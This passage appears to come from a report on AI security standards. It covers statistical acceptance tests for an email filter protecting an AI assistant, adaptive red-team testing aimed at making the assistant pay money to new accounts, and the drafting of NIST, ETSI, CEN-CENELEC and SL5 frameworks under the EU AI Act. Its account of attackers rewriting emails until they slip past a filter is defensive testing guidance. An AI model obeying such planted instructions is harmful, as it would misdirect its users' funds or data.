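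The study therefore doesn't refute Ron Ross of NIST, who told C4ISRNET that it was a "false argument" to call an organisation compliant but not secure, and that "compliance does work". An organisation that has implemented hundreds of controls is probably harder to attack than before, but it can still be open to an attack that none of them addresses, as Target was two months after its audit.

Settling whether the controls work would take field evidence, and there seems to be almost none for AI. No public study appears to compare attacks on companies that do threat modelling for AI with attacks on those that don't, or to isolate the effect of any single AI control. Part of the difficulty is the number of companies such a study would need. Suppose 2 per cent of companies suffer a serious attack on an AI system each year, and threat modelling halves that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting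 the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 companies of each kind for a year.

Even then the comparison could be misleading. Companies that do threat modelling probably have better security staff, who would prevent some attacks anyway, and better logs, which would help them detect attacks that other companies miss. Insurers are well placed to collect this evidence, since they ask customers about their controls and later see their claims. For now, a company that wants to know whether a control works has to test it itself.

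### An acceptance criterion for the email filter

Suppose the building firm will buy the filter only if at most 2 per cent of malicious emails get past it. The supplier runs 1,000 such emails through the filter and 12 get past, or 1.2 per cent. That rate is within the limit, but if the supplier had used another 1,000 emails of the same kind, 8 or 20 might have got past.

A confidence interval shows how much of the result could be luck. If a proportion *p* of *n* emails get through, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) for 95 per cent confidence is

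(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 12 failures in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. If the firm requires the whole interval to be below 2 per cent, the filter fails. With 36 failures in 3,000, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 0.9–1.7 per cent, so the filter passes.

Small tests can make a filter look better than it is. If a supplier tries 100 emails and the filter stops them all, the interval for the failure rate still extends to 3.7 per cent, so the firm has less assurance than it had from 12 failures in 1,000. The emails also have to be reasonably different from one another. If the supplier wrote 20 and reworded each of them 50 times, the test is closer to 20 emails than 1,000. The firm should also run its own genuine emails through the filter to check that it doesn't block everything.

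The interval applies only to emails like those in the test set. A criminal who buys the same filter can rewrite his email until it gets past his own copy, then send the firm that version. The filter's average failure rate could still be 1.2 per cent even if it fails on nearly every email he sends.

The firm can measure this by hiring a tester who knows how the filter works. She gets 100 aims, such as making the assistant pay £4,800 to a new account, and 200 attempts at each, and she sees the result of every attempt before writing the next. The firm counts the aims she achieves, since a criminal needs only one email to work. The results below are invented, but the intervals follow from the formula:

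| Test | What the firm counts | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Emails that get past the filter | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Larger fixed set | Emails that get past the filter | 36 of 3,000 | 1.2% | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| Adaptive tester, filter only | Aims for which an email gets past | 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Adaptive tester, whole assistant | Aims that move money to a new account | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

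In the last row, the tester attacks the assistant while the payment limits described earlier are in place. Her emails still get past the filter, but the payment software rejects any account that isn't on file. The payment rule is ordinary code, so an engineer can also read it and confirm that nothing the assistant submits can add an account. Without that evidence, an upper limit of 3.7 per cent would be uncomfortable. Nobody can confirm by reading a language model's weights that it will ignore a malicious email.

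The firm could therefore write its criterion for the whole assistant:

- **When:** before the assistant goes into service, and after any change to the model, the filter or the payment software.
- **Attacker:** a tester who knows how all three work but has no staff password, with 200 attempts at each of 100 aims.
- **Pass:** no attempt moves money to an account that isn't on file or sends private information out of the firm.
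- **After a failure:** the firm fixes the cause, and the tester starts again with new aims that the supplier hasn't seen.

The firm would keep the 1.2 per cent figure as a baseline for checking the filter after updates. If the same 1,000 emails produce 40 failures instead of 12, something has gone wrong with the filter, and the firm can find that out in an afternoon without paying the tester to come back.

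## How standards bodies draft, approve and revise the documents

The procedure a publisher follows affects how specific its framework can be and how long a mistake stays in it. The building firm can rewrite its test for the email filter in an afternoon, but CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the EU's standard on AI cybersecurity, need the approval of national members from 34 countries before a draft becomes a European Standard.

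### Four routes to publication

NIST writes its own guidance and asks for comments as it drafts, but nobody outside NIST votes on the result. For the overlays, it began with a concept paper and a Slack channel where outsiders can talk to the project's lead researchers. It released the January 2026 outline six days before a workshop and asked for comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for the first full draft. Organisations outside government can ignore the overlays, so an imperfect one would do them limited harm.

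ETSI published its 13 principles as a technical specification, TS 104 223, before turning them into the European Standard EN 304 223. ETSI's own members can approve a specification, but a European Standard needs a vote by national standards bodies, which then adopt it in their countries. Publishing the specification first gave companies a text to work with before that vote. ETSI (2026) also announced a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI and add more prescriptive detail where necessary.

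CEN and CENELEC are developing AI standards at the request of the European Commission. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard, and national members then collect comments in a public enquiry. A formal vote normally follows. After the standard is published, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

The SL5 Task Force can publish on its own schedule. It spent nine months on workshops and research before releasing version 0.1, with help from a technical group of about 100 people. Thiergart and colleagues started with requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, because they want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They print their open questions beside the requirements and warn that "evidence that changes our assessment may change the requirements". The open questions help a company planning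 a data centre see which requirements are least settled, but requirements this open to change would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

| | NIST overlays | ETSI EN 304 223 | CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Concept paper | Technical specification | Commission request | Workshops and research |
| Who approves the text | NIST | National standards bodies | National members | The task force |
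| Effect under the EU AI Act | None | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it | None |

### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as data poisoning. The five headings in prEN 18282 come from this wording. The Article doesn't specify how often hidden text may fool a system that screens job applicants.

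A harmonised standard is meant to supply that kind of detail. A European standards body writes it at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have to disprove conformity. A company can comply another way, but it has to show that it meets the requirements.

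EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it does not give this protection because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act. The hiring company could follow every provision and still have to show separately that it complies with Article 15(5).

Authorities may have to accept a company's compliance with a cited standard, so they need a text they can check. The European Commission described its criteria for standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the product rather than the provider's competence or resources.

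Some wording in other frameworks would probably fail this review. NIST's outline lets each company choose how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and ETSI's phrase "proportionate protections" allows as much discretion. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the Commission's checklist to all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the drafts' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

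### Why an ISO standard was not enough

The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Citing an existing international standard would have saved time, but the Commission ruled this one unsuitable because ISO and the Act mean fundamentally different things by risk and have fundamentally different purposes for their management systems.

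ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation usually assesses against its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. Suppose the hiring company has 20 jobs to fill, and its system finds 20 good applicants but wrongly rejects 500 other qualified ones. The company might call the risk low because it met its objective, even though 500 people lost a fair chance at a job, which is the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent.

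CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. The Commission ruled only on quality management, so its ruling doesn't show that ISO's security standards would be unsuitable for Article 15(5), but the same difficulty could arise there. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* takes its general definition of risk from the Act, while its note on cybersecurity risk, based on ISO/IEC 27000, refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". The introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a provider could still read the note narrowly and leave the rejected applicants out of its assessment, so the Commission would have good reason to ask for a change.

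### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains the exceptional measures that their technical boards agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would still see each draft before the public enquiry.

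The boards also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and defer comments to the next version. Suppose a national member approves prEN 18282 but points out that its scope omits poisoned documents that a system retrieves while in use. CEN and CENELEC could still publish the standard with that gap. If the Commission then cited it, companies would get a presumption of conformity from a standard with a known fault. JTC 21 plans to start on the next version immediately, but companies would have to use the first one in the meantime.

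The enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to its Lithuanian listing, while DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, took comments until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome by early December. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still shows the standard as under development.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
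|---|---|---|
| NIST's first draft overlay | Early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025 | An outline for one use in January 2026 |
| NIST's first two volumes in draft | By 30 June 2026 | Neither had appeared by early December |
| All NIST overlay volumes | 2027 | None had got past the concept paper or outline stage by early December |
| Enquiry on prEN 18282 | 27 August 2025 | Submitted on 7 May 2026 |
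| Publication of prEN 18282 | 12 January 2027 | Pending |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed the duties. It cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final law instead sets a fixed timetable, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Providers can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will apply even if the cybersecurity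 standard isn't ready.

EN 18286 shows roughly how long the last steps take. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October, about three months later. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the citation would come in mid-April. The hiring company would then have seven and a half months before its duties begin.

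That estimate is probably optimistic, because the Commission may need longer to judge whether tests for data poisoning are reproducible than to review a management standard. If citation comes after 2 December 2027, the hiring company will have to show compliance with Article 15(5) without the presumption. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill gaps. It would reconsider writing its own rules, called common specifications, if the finished standards were inadequate.

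NIST's delays have less serious legal consequences because private companies don't have to use the overlays. The delays also show that voting is only one cause of delay, since NIST doesn't need an outside vote.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half the experts. It is hard to tell who is right because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" might also be a consultant with corporate clients, so the campaign group wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

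Even accurate numbers would be a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. The EU gives the trade union confederation ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in every field, which would pay for fewer than four experts if each cost €100,000 a year.

Smaller groups have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Anyone can comment during a public enquiry, though they may have to pay to read the draft. DIN sells the English text of prEN 18282 from €149.80. In slides published by the Council of the EU, JTC 21 asks national bodies to send comments that reflect a national consensus, so a national committee may not forward an unusual objection.

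European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho raised the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but urged the Commission to encourage more openness. Public minutes would help security staff as well as campaigners. Without them, an engineer can't find out whether a committee dropped a numerical limit because of weak evidence or one member's objection.

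The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, is more open about some of its contributors. It names OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Contributors who work at AI developers know which controls a developer can carry out, but they also have a reason to prefer cheaper ones, because their employers would have to pay for them.

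### How agreement leads to general wording

Suppose one national member wants providers to test their systems every month, and another thinks once a year is enough. Both may accept the wording "at appropriate intervals", because each can read it as the interval it prefers. A fixed interval would give at least one of them a reason to vote against the draft.

The Commission's review provides some check on vague requirements, such as one that leaves an interval unspecified, because they leave room for arbitrary choices. Commission officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers and do not draft the text. They can point out that a requirement is too vague, and the Commission can refuse to cite the standard, but it can't choose the interval. The committee then has to reopen the argument that the vague wording let it avoid.

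How general a document's wording is also depends on who will use it. NIST needs nobody's vote, but it left most of the blanks in its January outline open because the same overlay has to fit many organisations. The SL5 draft can require two encryption devices from different suppliers partly because it is for a few wealthy companies facing the same kind of attacker. A standards body could therefore make its requirements more exact by writing for a narrower group of users, without changing its voting rules.

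### The cost of faster revision

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed reforms that it expects to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reforms would also allow wider use of specifications from outside the official bodies and let companies use interim results to support conformity. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. Even four years is slow for AI security, a field in which MITRE updates ATLAS monthly.

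If a whole standard were revised every year, companies would have to retest their systems and update their documents more often. If the hiring company needs six months to do this after each new edition, it would spend half its time catching up, compared with an eighth if editions came out every four years. Its customers may also have contracts that name different editions, and an authority couldn't easily compare a system tested last year with one tested this year. In the EU, the Commission also has to review each new edition of a harmonised standard before it gives a presumption of conformity.

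### Updating only what has changed

One solution is to keep the requirements stable and update the list of attacks separately. A standard could require the hiring company to test its system against every applicable attack on a named list. When researchers find a new way to hide instructions in a CV, the list's editors could add it without revising the standard.

If the standard always pointed to the latest threat list, however, its editors could change a company's legal duties overnight. The draft of prEN 18282 avoids this because it has no normative references, which are outside documents that users must follow. Providers identify the relevant threats themselves, so a careless provider could keep using an old list. A better rule would require a release dated no more than six months before testing begins, which an auditor could check by comparing the two dates.

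Updating the list won't help when the control itself needs to change. For example, if AI developers learn to compress their models, a bandwidth cap may become too high even though the attack is still the theft of weights. A versioned overlay suits this case because its publisher can change the cap without changing the underlying catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose the overlay format partly because it shows the "diff" between the overlay and the existing baseline. A security manager could also compare two versions of the overlay to see what changed.

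An overlay can still go out of date when a document it depends on changes. NIST already has reason to recheck the pairings in its January outline, because there is a new draft of its attack taxonomy. Each overlay should name the releases it uses, such as SP 800-53 Release 5.2.0 and the 2025 edition of the taxonomy. It should also state when the old version expires, so that companies don't have to change their controls on the day a new one appears.

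Some problems need to be fixed before the next scheduled version. A publisher could promise to review a control within 60 days of learning that a real attack had defeated it. Under a related procedure in EU law, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Restricting or withdrawing it can stop companies from relying on a faulty requirement, but JTC 21 would still have to write a replacement.

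Public incidents alone are an unreliable trigger for revising a framework, because companies may hide successful attacks and a state that steals model weights may never be caught. A publisher that waited for public incidents could leave the defences it recommends against states unchanged for years. It should also review a control when a tester defeats it under realistic conditions, and set a review date that applies even if nobody reports a failure.

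The standard could permanently require the hiring company to run a test before release and after each significant change to the model. A new attack using hidden text would go on the attack list in March, and the company would include it in its next test. If the attack got past every available filter, the publisher would review the control immediately instead of waiting for the next edition.
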